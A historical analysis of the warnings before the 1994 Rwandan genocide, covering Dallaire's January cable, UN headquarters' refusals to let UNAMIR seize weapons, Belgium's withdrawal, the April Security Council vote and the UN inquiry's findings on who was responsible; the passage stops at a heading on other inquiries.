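On 25 February Lode Willems, the head of Claes's private office, cabled Paul Noterdaeme, Belgium's ambassador to the UN, that security had deteriorated so much that it "could well lead to a new bloodbath". He warned that Belgian paratroopers might become "passive witnesses to genocide in Rwanda". The ministry wanted a stronger mandate for UNAMIR, and Noterdaeme sounded out the other governments and the Secretariat in New York.

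He replied three days later that the United States and Britain opposed strengthening the mandate and were considering withdrawing the peacekeepers "in the event of difficulties". Boutros-Ghali opposed any change to the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. Noterdaeme reported that Boutros-Ghali's reasons were both political and military.

Willems had used the word "genocide" to his own ambassador, Noterdaeme, but it is unclear whether Noterdaeme repeated it to the Americans and the British. When they answered, assassinations and militia violence in Kigali were public knowledge, so they could see that UNAMIR was in trouble without believing a prediction of genocide. They responded by considering withdrawal.

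On 1 March Boutros-Ghali also threatened withdrawal, telling an envoy from Habyarimana that UNAMIR might leave within 15 days unless the parties made progress on the transitional government. Adelman and Suhrke point out that the extremists wanted the UN to leave, so the threat strengthened their position. After the Belgian defence minister, Leo Delcroix, visited Rwanda in mid-March, Belgium again asked for a broader interpretation of the mandate, and the Secretariat again refused. On 5 April the Security Council extended the mission by slightly less than four months and made its continued support conditional on progress with the Accords.

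### Renewed war or extermination?

Most diplomats in Kigali worried most about a return to civil war. On 17 February the American ambassador, David Rawson, wrote to Washington about a possible coup by Hutu nationalists or the RPF, though he had no serious evidence that anyone was planning one. A few days later Dallaire reported that both armies might be preparing to break the peace agreement. He had evidence of RPF incursions into the demilitarised zone, but thought government sympathisers dressed as RPF soldiers might have staged them.

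Dallaire wrote, apparently in the same assessment, that there was plenty of information about weapons distribution and death squad target lists. He feared that any spark could have "catastrophic consequences". Someone in New York focused on the ceasefire could easily have read this as a warning of war.

UN officials in Kigali were unsure who the targets were. On 24 February Booh-Booh mentioned reports that the recent violence had targeted Tutsi, but said UNAMIR had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive. Dallaire discounted an ethnic motive at a meeting with the Belgian, French and American ambassadors on 2 March, and nobody there predicted genocide. The Canadian ambassador, Lucie Edwards, later recalled that human rights groups had told her about a year earlier of death squads whose main targets were Hutu opposition figures.

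There were good reasons for the confusion. Extremists were killing Hutu opponents as well as Tutsi, and they claimed that the militias existed to defend the country against the RPF, which may have been the militias' main purpose until late 1993. Massacres of Tutsi had also accompanied attacks by exiles from abroad in the early 1960s. An experienced observer could reasonably see Tutsi civilians as hostages to the war and conclude that peace would protect them.

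This reading led diplomats to press for the transitional government as quickly as possible. It would have put the RPF and opposition politicians in charge of the interior and justice ministries, where they might have been able to control the militias. Adelman and Suhrke pointed out that the extremists became readier to destroy the Accords by violence as the Accords came closer to taking effect. Pressing for a new government without strengthening the force meant to protect the transition therefore risked provoking the massacres that diplomats hoped to avoid.

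The confusion lasted into April. Adelman and Suhrke write that by the evening of 7 April Dallaire knew that a coup and systematic political murders were under way and civilians were dying, but did not recognise the killing as genocide. His instructions were to seek a ceasefire and restart the peace process.

### How clear was the picture?

Adelman and Suhrke concluded that virtually nobody foresaw the speed, scale and thoroughness of the genocide. George and Holl likewise thought that observers had expected violence but not its scale. Adelman and Suhrke nevertheless argued that policymakers should at least have prepared for the possibility of a death toll far above the hundreds or thousands killed in earlier massacres. Close observers expected large-scale killing of civilians if the war resumed, and enough information was available for policymakers to see that it might go that far.

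The strongest evidence that the scale of the killing was hard to foresee comes from the RPF. It had networks throughout Rwanda and good reason to fear for the Tutsi there, yet its leaders told Adelman and Suhrke that they had not anticipated killing on such a scale and had made no plans for it. They had not taken the extremists' broadcasts seriously enough because the broadcasts were so stupid. But the RPF may have had a motive for not seeing the danger, because its leaders would then have had to consider that their war was putting hundreds of thousands of people at risk.

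Adelman and Suhrke call this "mind-blindness" and suspect it in Washington, Paris and the Secretariat as well. Some independent evidence supports the American case. The Clinton administration was already trying to limit the cost of peacekeeping when it argued for a tiny force in September 1993, before the most alarming warnings arrived. The CIA paper never reached senior officials, so this reluctance cannot explain their failure to act on it.

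The word "genocide" may have made the warnings less effective. Human rights investigators used it in the legal sense, for killings of a few hundred people, while most officials associated it with the Holocaust and Cambodia. Someone who had heard the murder of 300 people called genocide might take a warning of genocide to mean a few hundred more deaths. Massacres in Burundi had also just killed tens of thousands of people with little international reaction, so even a prediction of mass killing could seem unexceptional.

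Everyone Adelman and Suhrke interviewed in 1995 knew the outcome, and many had reason to defend their conduct. Adelman and Suhrke acknowledged that people reconstruct their memories. Dobbs selected documents that foreshadow the genocide from a much larger number that do not. Neither collection can show how many equally alarming reports about other countries were not followed by mass killing. In March 1994 the UN was also dealing with crises in Bosnia, Angola, Haiti, Georgia and a dozen other places.

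By the end of February 1994, it was reasonably certain that people linked to the Rwandan state had organized massacres of Tutsi for more than three years, that militias were collecting weapons in the capital, and that extremists had openly threatened to destroy the peace agreement. Governments had reason to take precautions even if they did not expect half a million deaths. Even a one in ten chance of 50,000 deaths, the low estimate of deaths in Burundi, would have meant an expected toll of 5,000, more than twice the number of murders the human rights commission had counted.

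Few officials could have put these warnings together. The French cable was in Paris, the CIA projection had barely circulated in Washington, and Ndiaye's report had gone to a human rights body that met in Geneva. Boutros-Ghali had dissolved the Secretariat's office for collecting and analysing information, and only one person in DPKO followed Rwanda consistently, while also helping to run the mission.

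## What did the cable of January 1994 say, and how did UN headquarters answer it?

Dallaire addressed the January cable only to Major-General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser. That evening a few peacekeeping officials in New York read it and told the mission to do nothing until they sent further guidance. Over the next three weeks Dallaire and Booh-Booh kept asking for permission to seize illegal weapons, and DPKO kept refusing.

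### The text

The two-page cable, *Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994), later became known as the "genocide fax", but it does not contain the word "genocide". Dallaire's subject line was about an informant's safety, and he put the gravest allegation in the sixth paragraph.

Dallaire wrote that a "very very important government politician" had put him in contact with a senior trainer in the Interahamwe. The politician was Faustin Twagiramungu, the prime minister-designate of the transitional government. Dallaire did not meet the informant. According to testimony reproduced in France Génocide Tutsi's *L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire*, he assigned the meeting to Marchal, the Belgian commander in Kigali. Captain Frank Claeys and several African officers then met a man they knew as Jean-Pierre, whose surname was Turatsinze.

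Turatsinze told them that he had run the demonstrations in Kigali on Saturday 8 January, when opposition deputies were due at a ceremony in parliament. The organisers had planned to assassinate deputies as they arrived or left. They also hoped to provoke the RPF battalion stationed in the parliament building under the Arusha Accords into firing on the crowd and restarting the civil war. If the Belgian peacekeepers used force, the demonstrators were to kill some of them to guarantee that Belgium withdrew its contingent. Forty-eight army commandos in plain clothes and at least one minister had taken part.

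Turatsinze said the Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men in army camps outside the capital, and that they were now scattered around Kigali in groups of 40. He said the militia's main purpose before UNAMIR arrived had been to defend the city against the RPF, but that he had since been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali. The purpose of the order was his own inference. Dallaire wrote that the informant "suspects it is for their extermination" and had said, as an example, that his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes.

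The informant offered to lead the peacekeepers to a cache of at least 135 rifles supplied by the army, and said he had already handed out 110 weapons. In return he wanted protection for himself, his wife and their four children.

Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours, possibly at dawn on Wednesday 12 January. He had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and had not fully ruled out a trap, perhaps one meant to hurt Twagiramungu. He had not yet told Booh-Booh, his civilian superior, but planned to see him first thing in the morning. He ended with a French motto that means roughly "where there's a will, there's a way", and "Allons-y" ("let's go").

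In the cable, Dallaire told New York that he planned to raid the arms caches. He asked for guidance only about protecting the informant, because the mission had no experience of that. Officials there had about a day to stop the raid if they disapproved. The Washington Times (2004), in its report of his later testimony to the Rwanda tribunal, instead described the cable as a request for permission to carry out the raid.

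### The first night in New York

According to Dobbs (2014), in *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"*, Dallaire's cable reached headquarters in New York at 6.45 p.m. on 10 January, but he dated it 11 January because it was already past midnight in Rwanda, which was seven hours ahead. Headquarters sent its first reply that same evening, so the reply is dated a day earlier than the cable.

Baril took the cable to Riza, who supervised the mission. At a conference in The Hague in 2014, Riza said he could only have reacted "with very high alarm". In the transcript, published by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, he recalled discussing the cable for some hours with Baril and Hédi Annabi, the head of DPKO's Africa section. He thought the desk officer for Rwanda and a legal officer were there too.

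Annan was in New York but does not seem to have taken part. Riza said in an earlier interview, Frontline's *Iqbal Riza*, that he and his colleagues must have briefed Annan a day or two later, and that Annan supported the decision. The reply went out in Annan's name, but Dobbs found markings on it which show that Riza drafted it.

Riza replied to Booh-Booh rather than to Dallaire. He found the information worrying but noted "certain inconsistencies", and he asked for Booh-Booh's considered assessment. He told UNAMIR to carry out no reconnaissance and take no other action, including on the request for protection, until New York sent clear guidance. Fred Eckhard, a UN spokesman, said three years later that officials felt they had to keep Dallaire "on a leash".

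### Telling the president

Booh-Booh supported Dallaire in his answer on 11 January. He reported that Twagiramungu had "total, repeat total, confidence" in the informant, who would have to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Dallaire would reconnoitre and rehearse before the raid, use overwhelming force, and call the raid off at any sign of undue risk.

Riza refused later that day, again in Annan's name. He told Booh-Booh and Dallaire that the raid clearly went beyond UNAMIR's mandate. The "overriding consideration", he wrote, was to avoid a course of action "that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

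Instead, he told them to see President Habyarimana urgently, if they felt the informant was absolutely reliable, and tell him that the Interahamwe was training men and distributing weapons in Kigali. They were to assume that the president did not know this, and insist that he report within 48 hours on what he had done about it. Before seeing him, they were to brief the Belgian, French and American ambassadors and ask them to make similar protests. If violence broke out, the UN would take the information to the Security Council.

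The assumption that Habyarimana did not know was weak. The United Nations inquiry found that Dallaire had complained to him only a week earlier about arms reaching his supporters. Habyarimana had replied that he was unaware of it and would tell them to stop if it was true. Riza later defended the approach by saying that Habyarimana had signed the Arusha Accords and was responsible for carrying them out. He also pointed out that Habyarimana was himself murdered as the genocide began. Turatsinze had told the peacekeepers that the president did not fully control his party, so trying to separate him from the extremists made some sense.

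Dallaire and Booh-Booh met President Habyarimana on 12 January. Dallaire reported to Annan that Habyarimana was "very scared" by what they told him, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables. Habyarimana denied knowing about the militia's activities, promised to investigate and suggested that they raise the matter with his party, the MRND. They did so the same day, and so the MRND, which they suspected, learned that the UN knew about its weapons.

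The MRND leaders denied everything. Booh-Booh reported that they and President Habyarimana had seemed bewildered by how specific the UN's information was, and that the party's president was said to have then ordered weapons to be distributed faster. Booh-Booh still thought the confrontation had been a good idea, because it might force the extremists to find other ways of jeopardising the peace process. Habyarimana never told UNAMIR what he had done about the weapons.

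### The refusals up to 3 February

Turatsinze continued to cooperate while he waited for an answer about his safety. On the evening of 12 January he took a Senegalese peacekeeper into the MRND's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles in canvas bags, with sealed boxes of ammunition. The next evening he showed peacekeepers weapons at three other places in the city, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Genocide Fax*. More than 100 rifles were near his home.

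New York had also refused to let the mission protect Turatsinze. Dallaire said in The Hague that he had only wanted to put him on the first transport plane out of the country with some cash. UNAMIR officers told Turatsinze of the refusal on 20 January. When they asked to see the lists of Tutsi he said he had compiled, he replied, "Where is my security?" On 10 February he told them that the militia was sending him to Congo for commando training. He went to Tanzania instead and joined the RPF.

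Dallaire raised the issue of weapons again in a long memorandum on 31 January, arguing that the mission already had the authority to recover them. On 2 February Booh-Booh cabled Annan that the city was suffering nightly grenade attacks, assassination attempts and political and ethnic killings, and that militias were stockpiling arms and might be about to distribute them. He asked for approval to begin "determined and selective" operations against confirmed caches. The next day Dallaire reported that the Rwandan defence minister had asked UNAMIR to help crack down on illegal weapons.

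Annan replied on 3 February that UNAMIR "cannot take an active role" in recovering weapons and should confine itself to a "monitoring function". Dallaire treated this as permission for his troops to form an outer cordon while Rwandan gendarmes did the searching. He recalled in The Hague that they managed only a couple of these operations. Although he briefed the gendarmes just three hours beforehand, the news leaked and the weapons were gone when the searchers arrived. He and Booh-Booh asked again on 15 February for a more active role, and Annan again held them to the mandate.

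### Who saw the cable

Within DPKO, Baril, Riza, Annabi and Annan all saw the cable. The UN's two under-secretaries-general for political affairs, Marrack Goulding and James Jonah, both told the UN inquiry that they did not see it when it arrived.

The inquiry found a copy of the cable in the files of the Secretary-General's office, but Boutros-Ghali maintained that nobody showed it to him until later. His telephone calls to Booh-Booh and Habyarimana on 14 January are consistent with that, since the notes of the calls concern the delay in forming a government and its cost to the UN. He told Habyarimana that the UN trusted his leadership but would have to withdraw unless there was progress. Turatsinze had just told the peacekeepers that the extremists wanted to drive out the Belgians, the strongest part of the force.

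Riza said in The Hague that Boutros-Ghali's staff often sent DPKO instructions about cables they had read. When they sent none about this one, he assumed they were content.

Riza also explained why he did not go to the Security Council. He had doubts about the information, wanted to hear Habyarimana's reaction first, and expected the French and American governments to pass the news to their own missions in New York. Boutros-Ghali's office also controlled DPKO's contacts with the Council. Riza conceded that it may have been a mistake for DPKO not to take the initiative.

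Boutros-Ghali later claimed, in his introduction to the UN's published documents on Rwanda, that his special adviser, Gharekhan, had briefed the Council on UNAMIR's reports on 12 January. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador and the Council's president that month, did not remember any such briefing. He wrote to Boutros-Ghali, who invited him to a meeting with Gharekhan. Gharekhan told him that nobody kept records of the Council's informal meetings. The museum's editors found no evidence that anyone raised the cable with the Council on 12 January.

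The information would have been useful to the members. On 4 January Kovanda had reported to Prague that most delegations thought the Rwandan peace process was going rather well.

Riza had the cable's allegations passed to three governments, and he later said that their ambassadors had received copies of the cable, so "suppression", the word used in the encyclopedia article *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, is too strong. The public learned of the cable only after the genocide, when *The New Yorker* published it. Ferroggiaro (2001) reproduced the copy that a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives used at a hearing in May 1998.

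### The dispute over the mandate

The argument was over how to read Resolution 872, in which the Security Council had created UNAMIR without the weapons-recovery task planned at Arusha. Dallaire and Riza drew opposite conclusions from its phrase about a weapons-secure area "established by the parties".

Dallaire pointed out that neither side was supposed to hold or move weapons in the area. He therefore thought he could mount operations to stop violations, although his mission came under Chapter VI of the UN Charter. He called this interpretation "VI plus". His memorandum of 31 January also quoted the clause in the Accords about recovering weapons.

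Riza replied that UNAMIR's job was to help the parties make Kigali weapons-secure, "not go and recover weapons". Annan made the same point in a cable in mid-February, using the words "by repeat by the parties".

The text supports Riza's position. The Accords were an agreement between the Rwandan parties, but UNAMIR took its orders from the Security Council, which had chosen not to give it the task of removing weapons. Dallaire could fairly answer that a weapons-secure area means little if nobody removes the weapons. Riza had told the mission to inform Habyarimana that the militia's activities violated the area, so he and Dallaire disagreed only about who could enforce it.

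The defence minister's request in early February weakened Riza's position, since one of the parties was now asking for help. Riza objected on practical grounds. He was not willing to let a force of about 1,500 take over the job when the Rwandan army, with more than 30,000 men, claimed that it could not search the city by itself.

The rules on using force were also unsettled. In November 1993 Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement, including a paragraph that allowed his troops to use all available means to stop executions and attacks on refugees. Headquarters never formally replied, and Baril told the UN inquiry that headquarters had no procedure for approving such drafts. Dallaire treated the silence as approval, as Riza did with the silence from Boutros-Ghali's office. The inquiry later declined to criticise the Secretariat's reading of the mandate but did criticise what followed.

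### How reliable was Turatsinze?

Turatsinze had a Hutu father and a Tutsi mother, and his wife was Tutsi. He drove for an MRND politician before one of the party's leaders used him as a go-between with the Interahamwe. By early 1994 his superiors suspected him of selling the militia's weapons to rebels in Burundi, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum. That suspicion gave him a practical reason to want to leave Rwanda.

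The informant's wife told tribunal investigators in 2003 that he had confided in her around the start of 1994 that the party was planning massacres. She said he told her that if he stayed in the party, he would have to start by killing her and his own mother. Her statement suggests that he believed what he told the peacekeepers, although she gave it nine years after the genocide.

The judges who convicted Colonel Bagosora in 2008 examined some of his claims.

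| Turatsinze's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The army was arming and training the Interahamwe | The tribunal agreed |
| The militia had hidden rifles in Kigali | Peacekeepers saw them on 12 and 13 January |
| Extremists would kill Belgian soldiers to make Belgium withdraw | Rwandan soldiers killed ten on 7 April, and Belgium withdrew |
| He had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali | The tribunal was sceptical and cited evidence of lists of suspected RPF collaborators |
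| The purpose was to exterminate the Tutsi | Militiamen did kill Tutsi en masse from April, but the judges thought the weapons and training might have been for a new war with the RPF |
| The army had given him commando training | The tribunal found this incorrect |

The informant's claims about rifles and training are the best supported, and were also the easiest to check. The judges reasoned that the genocide in April does not by itself prove that his information was reliable in January. The evidence on the lists is mixed. Dobbs wrote in the *New York Times*, in an article reproduced by France Génocide Tutsi, that according to the judges the militia's lists of suspected opponents were "not focused exclusively on ethnicity". Ethnicity may still have been one of the criteria.

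Officials also disagreed about Turatsinze at the time. UNAMIR had no unit that could evaluate intelligence, so it sent his reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. In a report of 2 February, Major Hock, the analyst there who covered Rwanda, rated the information on weapons caches as neither "very reliable" nor "particularly useable". Peacekeepers had seen rifles in the MRND's headquarters three weeks earlier. Hock told the Belgian Senate in 1997 that he had distrusted Turatsinze as a deserter who might be after money or asylum.

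The French embassy called the information "serious" and "plausible" in a dispatch of 12 January, and noted that it fitted a sudden rise in violence in the capital. But because Twagiramungu opposed President Habyarimana, the embassy thought somebody might be spreading disinformation to discredit the president. Twagiramungu later changed his mind, and by 1997 he was calling Turatsinze a "little bandit".

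Some witnesses at the tribunal speculated that Turatsinze had been an RPF agent all along. Dobbs found no reliable evidence for this, though the RPF learned very quickly that UNAMIR had a source in the militia.

### What a careful reader could have done

On the night of 10 January, Riza had good reasons to stop the raid. He had a single unverified source, a politician with a motive to embarrass the president, and a commander who conceded that it might be a trap. Dallaire later testified that he had acted largely on instinct. Only the 420 or so Belgians in UNAMIR were well equipped, and Riza feared that the army in Kigali could overwhelm the force. He remembered the peacekeepers who had died in Somalia while trying to take weapons from militias. A failed raid might also have led to the Belgian deaths that the extremists wanted.

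This argument was weaker three days later. By then the peacekeepers had seen army-type rifles in the ruling party's headquarters, although the parties had agreed not to keep such rifles in the city. The discovery was reason enough to press Habyarimana when his 48 hours ran out, even though it did not confirm the alleged plan to exterminate the Tutsi. It is unclear whether UN headquarters knew, because none of the cables in the museum's list is described as a report on what the peacekeepers saw.

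Dallaire wrote in the cable that, according to the informant, hostilities might resume "if political deadlock ends", and violence could come on the day of the ceremonies or the day after. Riza told Frontline that the cable had predicted killings within days, and that the danger seemed less urgent when weeks passed without a dramatic increase. But the deadlock did not end in January, February or March, so the relative quiet was no evidence against the warning.

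Riza's defence of not going to the Security Council is more convincing. He argued that members would have debated the matter, refused a stronger mandate and spent months looking for more troops. The United States and Britain did oppose a stronger mandate in February, which supports his argument. Still, a briefing would have taken little effort, and members would have been better informed when they renewed the mission in April.

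He also said that UNAMIR's reports over the following weeks described violence, arms distribution and a breakdown of the ceasefire, but never preparations for genocide. His account is largely fair. Booh-Booh's cable of 2 February warned of danger to UN staff and "the population at large", and Booh-Booh sought the operations partly to keep the mission safe. Officials in New York who had half forgotten the informant would have found little in the cable to remind them of extermination.

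The refusal to protect Turatsinze is the hardest decision to defend. Helping him would not have required force, and the case for it did not depend on whether he was telling the truth. He claimed to have the lists of Tutsi, which could have shown whether the militia was registering suspected rebels or all Tutsi. He may have been bluffing, but flying six people out of Kigali would have been an easy way to find out.

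## What did the official inquiries into Rwanda conclude, and whom did they hold responsible?

In January 1994 officials in New York disagreed about what UNAMIR was allowed to do. After the killing began in April, governments argued over whether it should stay in Rwanda at all, and the later inquiries had to explain what those governments decided over the next ten weeks.

### Belgium withdraws

Belgium at first wanted UNAMIR to do more. On 8 April, the day after Rwandan soldiers killed the ten Belgian peacekeepers, Claes asked Boutros-Ghali to extend the mandate so that the mission could protect Rwandan politicians and help foreigners leave. Noterdaeme replied from New York the same day that the Security Council would not turn UNAMIR into an enforcement mission, and that several Western members doubted it was still useful. The National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton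 White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015) summarises both messages.

Four days later Claes met Boutros-Ghali in Bonn and told him that Belgium was pulling out. According to the UN's minutes, he said that the Arusha peace plan was dead and that 20,000 people had died despite UNAMIR's presence. He also said, wrongly, that the Ghanaian troops had fled. He did not want Belgium to leave alone, so he asked the UN to suspend the whole mission, and Belgian diplomats lobbied Council members to withdraw it. The Belgian soldiers left on 19 April, according to their former chief of staff's testimony in *The Belgian Withdrawal Was Not a Rout* (2007).

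Belgian peacekeepers abandoned about 2,000 people at the École Technique Officielle (ETO), a school in Kigali, on 11 April, after French troops had evacuated the foreigners. Militiamen and soldiers had waited outside for days. The Belgians at times pretended to the refugees that they were not leaving. After they drove away, the men outside killed many of those left behind. Boniface Ngulinzira, foreign minister during the Arusha talks, had asked the French to take him too. They refused, and he died in the massacres that followed.

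Headquarters had treated foreigners differently. On 9 April Riza, in Annan's name, told Dallaire that he could go beyond his mandate if that was essential for evacuating foreign nationals, though his troops could still fight only in self-defence. The United Nations inquiry found no consistent orders about protecting Rwandan civilians.

### The vote of 21 April

The American government already wanted UNAMIR to leave when Belgium announced its decision. On 9 April Richard Clarke, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, emailed colleagues that the mission was clearly not working and that the United States should seek a consensus to end it. By about 11 April the staff had asked the State Department to draft a resolution. The National Security Archive argues from these dates that Washington was not merely supporting an ally. Fisher says in *Declassified Documents Shed Light on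 the Effect of UN Decision to Withdraw* that the Americans decided before the Belgian peacekeepers died. The documents do not support this, because Clarke wrote his email two days after their deaths, but they do show that he was looking for a mission to refuse in September 1993.

The Secretariat hesitated over whether to keep UNAMIR in Rwanda. On 13 April DPKO drafted two options: keep the force without the Belgians for three weeks while the parties negotiated a ceasefire, or reduce it at once to a small political presence. Boutros-Ghali, who was travelling in Europe, preferred to try the first before the second, and his envoy wrote that he had never favoured withdrawal. However, an American intelligence report of 11 April cites a senior UN official as saying that Boutros-Ghali thought the force must leave unless there was a ceasefire. On 18 April DPKO told Kigali that it intended to raise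 a total withdrawal with the Council. By the next day it had added reinforcement to the options.

Nigeria, on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members, had proposed a stronger force. According to *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro 2001), the State Department told its diplomats on 15 April to oppose any effort to keep UNAMIR in Rwanda. Britain and Russia preferred a small remnant, and the United States accepted this once it was clear that full withdrawal lacked the votes. Boutros-Ghali told the Nigerian ambassador that he felt he was "fighting alone", but his written report to the Council did not recommend reinforcement. On 21 April all the members, including Nigeria, voted to cut the force to about 270.

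The Security Council's members knew that people were being massacred, since their resolution deplored the deaths of thousands of civilians. Two days earlier Eric Schwartz, another White House official, had passed on a warning from Human Rights Watch that the peacekeepers were protecting perhaps 25,000 Rwandans, and asked whether anyone had considered it. On the day of the vote his colleague Susan Rice wrote in her notes of a meeting, "How do we protect people if forces are withdrawn?" The National Security Archive's *22 Years Later US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016) reproduces the question.

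On 17 April Dallaire reported that leaving his troops as they were was wasteful and dangerous, and that they needed more resources and authority or some of them should leave. Two days later he argued against a complete withdrawal and asked to keep at least 250 people, close to the number the Council approved. Ferroggiaro writes that Rwanda's interim government, whose ambassador sat in on the Council's debate, decided on the weekend of 17 April to extend the killing to the rest of the country.

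### Avoiding the word "genocide"

American intelligence analysts recognised the killing as genocide before American officials used the word in public. On 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency described the army's killing as a genocide aimed at Tutsi leaders and reported that senior members of the interim government were directing the violence.

A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May advised caution about calling the killings genocide because such a finding might oblige the US government to "do something". State Department lawyers did not think it would. Alan Kreczko, a White House legal adviser, wrote on 26 May that a finding of genocide created no legal duty to stop the killing but would increase the political pressure to act, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014).

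On 21 May the State Department's senior officials asked Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, to let American diplomats say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, and he agreed. American RadioWorks recounts that a spokesperson was still using that phrase in June. Christopher himself spoke of genocide on 10 June. At the UN, Boutros-Ghali had used the word on American television on 4 May. The Security Council's statement of 30 April nearly quoted the Genocide Convention's definition but did not use the word "genocide". Its resolution of 8 June said "acts of genocide" because China objected to "genocide" alone.

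The UN inquiry concluded that some states avoided the word "genocide" because they lacked the will to act, and it called this deplorable. US government papers largely confirm that motive. But using the word did not bring troops. Nine days after Secretary of State Warren Christopher used it, the UN force in Rwanda, UNAMIR, had 503 people.

### Waiting for troops

On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider its cut to UNAMIR and think about using force, because an estimated 200,000 people had died. His envoy reported on 3 May that no delegation supported enforcement. Members then asked for contingency plans but said they did not expect firm recommendations. Booh-Booh's draft from Kigali would have given UNAMIR the power to stop the killing of civilians. In the version it presented on 9 May, the Secretariat referred instead to ensuring safe conditions for people in need and ruled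 out enforcement.

The United States preferred zones along Rwanda's borders to a force in Kigali, and Dallaire criticised the idea. In an interagency call around 11 May, White House and State Department staff argued for a stronger operation, but the Pentagon resisted. The Pentagon had also advised against jamming the radio station that was directing killers to their victims, calling the idea "ineffective and expensive". The RPF, which was winning the war, thought 5,500 peacekeepers were too many.

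The Council approved the force on 17 May, but few countries offered soldiers. Some African governments were willing to send troops if others would pay for and equip them. On 20 June Dallaire cabled that all eight of his armoured vehicles were out of action and that he had been without fuel for three days. He called the response "nothing less than scandalous". According to Fisher, new troops arrived in mid-August, a month after the RPF had won.

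France, by contrast, offered to intervene in mid-June, and its first troops entered Rwanda on 22 June, the day the Council authorised the operation with five of its fifteen members abstaining. The UN inquiry pointed out that thousands of soldiers were suddenly available after DPKO had spent a month asking for troops. This is stronger evidence that governments had been unwilling to send soldiers than UNAMIR's troop shortage alone, because it shows that troops existed and could reach Rwanda. It does not show that any government would have put them under UN command.

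### The United Nations inquiry

Annan, who ran the UN's peacekeeping department in 1994 and became Secretary-General in 1997, proposed an independent inquiry in March 1999, and the Security Council supported the proposal. He appointed Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, Han Sung-Joo, a former South Korean foreign minister, and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian general. They began work in June and published their report on 16 December.

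The inquiry's members could see all the UN's files, including its coded cables, and interviewed more than 100 people, but they did not see national governments' papers. Carlsson told reporters that they had also been unable to interview Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN in 1994 and by then secretary of state (United Nations, *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team*, 1999). They therefore knew more about what ambassadors had said in the Council than about why they had said it. Their report described the United States as sympathetic to Belgium's campaign for withdrawal. Clarke's emails, released much later, describe a more active role for the White House.

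The inquiry called the lack of resources and will the "overriding failure", and traced it to the planning of the mission. Dallaire told its members that his reconnaissance team had lacked the expertise to analyse Rwandan politics. He had not known of Ndiaye's report on the massacres, and said that if he had, he would have reconsidered how many troops he needed. Nobody planned what UNAMIR should do if the peace process collapsed.

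Poor analysis continued after 6 April. Booh-Booh and Dallaire cabled on 8 April that the Presidential Guard was leading a planned campaign of terror that included the massacre of Tutsi. Yet both men, the Secretariat and the Council kept treating the crisis mainly as a broken ceasefire that negotiators had to restore. The Council's press statement of 15 April did not mention the massacres. Carlsson and his colleagues called this approach a costly error of judgement.

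The inquiry also found that information had not reached the whole Council. It said that Annan and Riza should have briefed Boutros-Ghali on the January cable, and that the Council should have heard about it by early February at the latest, when it was clear that Habyarimana had done nothing. Telling three embassies in Kigali was not enough. In March the mission requested 48 more military observers in a draft report to the Council, but the final version omitted the request. Some non-permanent members realised that the killings were genocide only when human rights and aid organisations told them.

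Better information might have helped those members, but a lack of it cannot explain the decisions of Belgium, France and the United States, which UNAMIR had kept informed. The inquiry also blamed these three countries for not responding. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, later suggested in a debate summarised by the United Nations (2000) that the Secretariat had told the Council so little partly because officials thought, probably correctly, that members did not have the stomach for the truth.

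The inquiry's members did not entirely agree about how much the Secretariat could have foreseen. Their report said that any information about a plan to exterminate a group needed an immediate and determined response. Han told reporters that it had been difficult, if not impossible, for officials to conclude from the cable that genocide was coming. His remark was more lenient toward the Secretariat than the report was, but both statements can be true, since a warning may deserve urgent attention without justifying a firm prediction.

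### Whom it held responsible

The report held many people and institutions responsible. It blamed Boutros-Ghali and DPKO for the mistaken analysis, for recommending too small a force and for failing to solve its supply problems. Boutros-Ghali was away from New York for much of the crucial period but received almost daily cables, and the inquiry thought he could have argued harder for reinforcement. It blamed the Security Council for weakening the mandate, cutting the force and being slow to reverse the cut. Belgium was entitled to grieve for its soldiers, but the inquiry found its campaign to have all other countries' troops withdrawn too "difficult to understand".

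The inquiry also criticized UNAMIR. Some of the peacekeepers assigned to protect politicians fled or did not resist when soldiers came for them. Bangladeshi troops refused to let Belgian colleagues take refuge in a stadium, and Belgian peacekeepers began taking orders from their country's evacuation force. The inquiry called the manner of the troops' departure from the ETO disgraceful. It also recorded that other peacekeepers, particularly the Ghanaians and Tunisians who stayed, had saved many lives.

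Finally, it held responsible the many states that sent nothing at all. Carlsson told reporters that these included Sweden.

When a reporter asked whether Annan had been negligent, Carlsson answered that the inquiry's task was to find out the truth, not to enforce accountability. The report is therefore a limited guide to blame. It describes what each body did wrong but rarely which mistake mattered most, and it recommended no action against anyone. Carlsson summed up by saying there was "no mathematical formula for apportioning blame".

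The Security Council did not formally discuss the report until 14 April 2000. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, accepted his country's shortcomings. The Malaysian ambassador complained that the evidence came only from the RPF and its collaborators, and that the inquiry should have interviewed Rwandans in exile. This complaint seems overstated for the findings on the UN, which rest heavily on the UN's own cables, but it is stronger for the inquiry's descriptions of events inside Rwanda.

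### Five other inquiries

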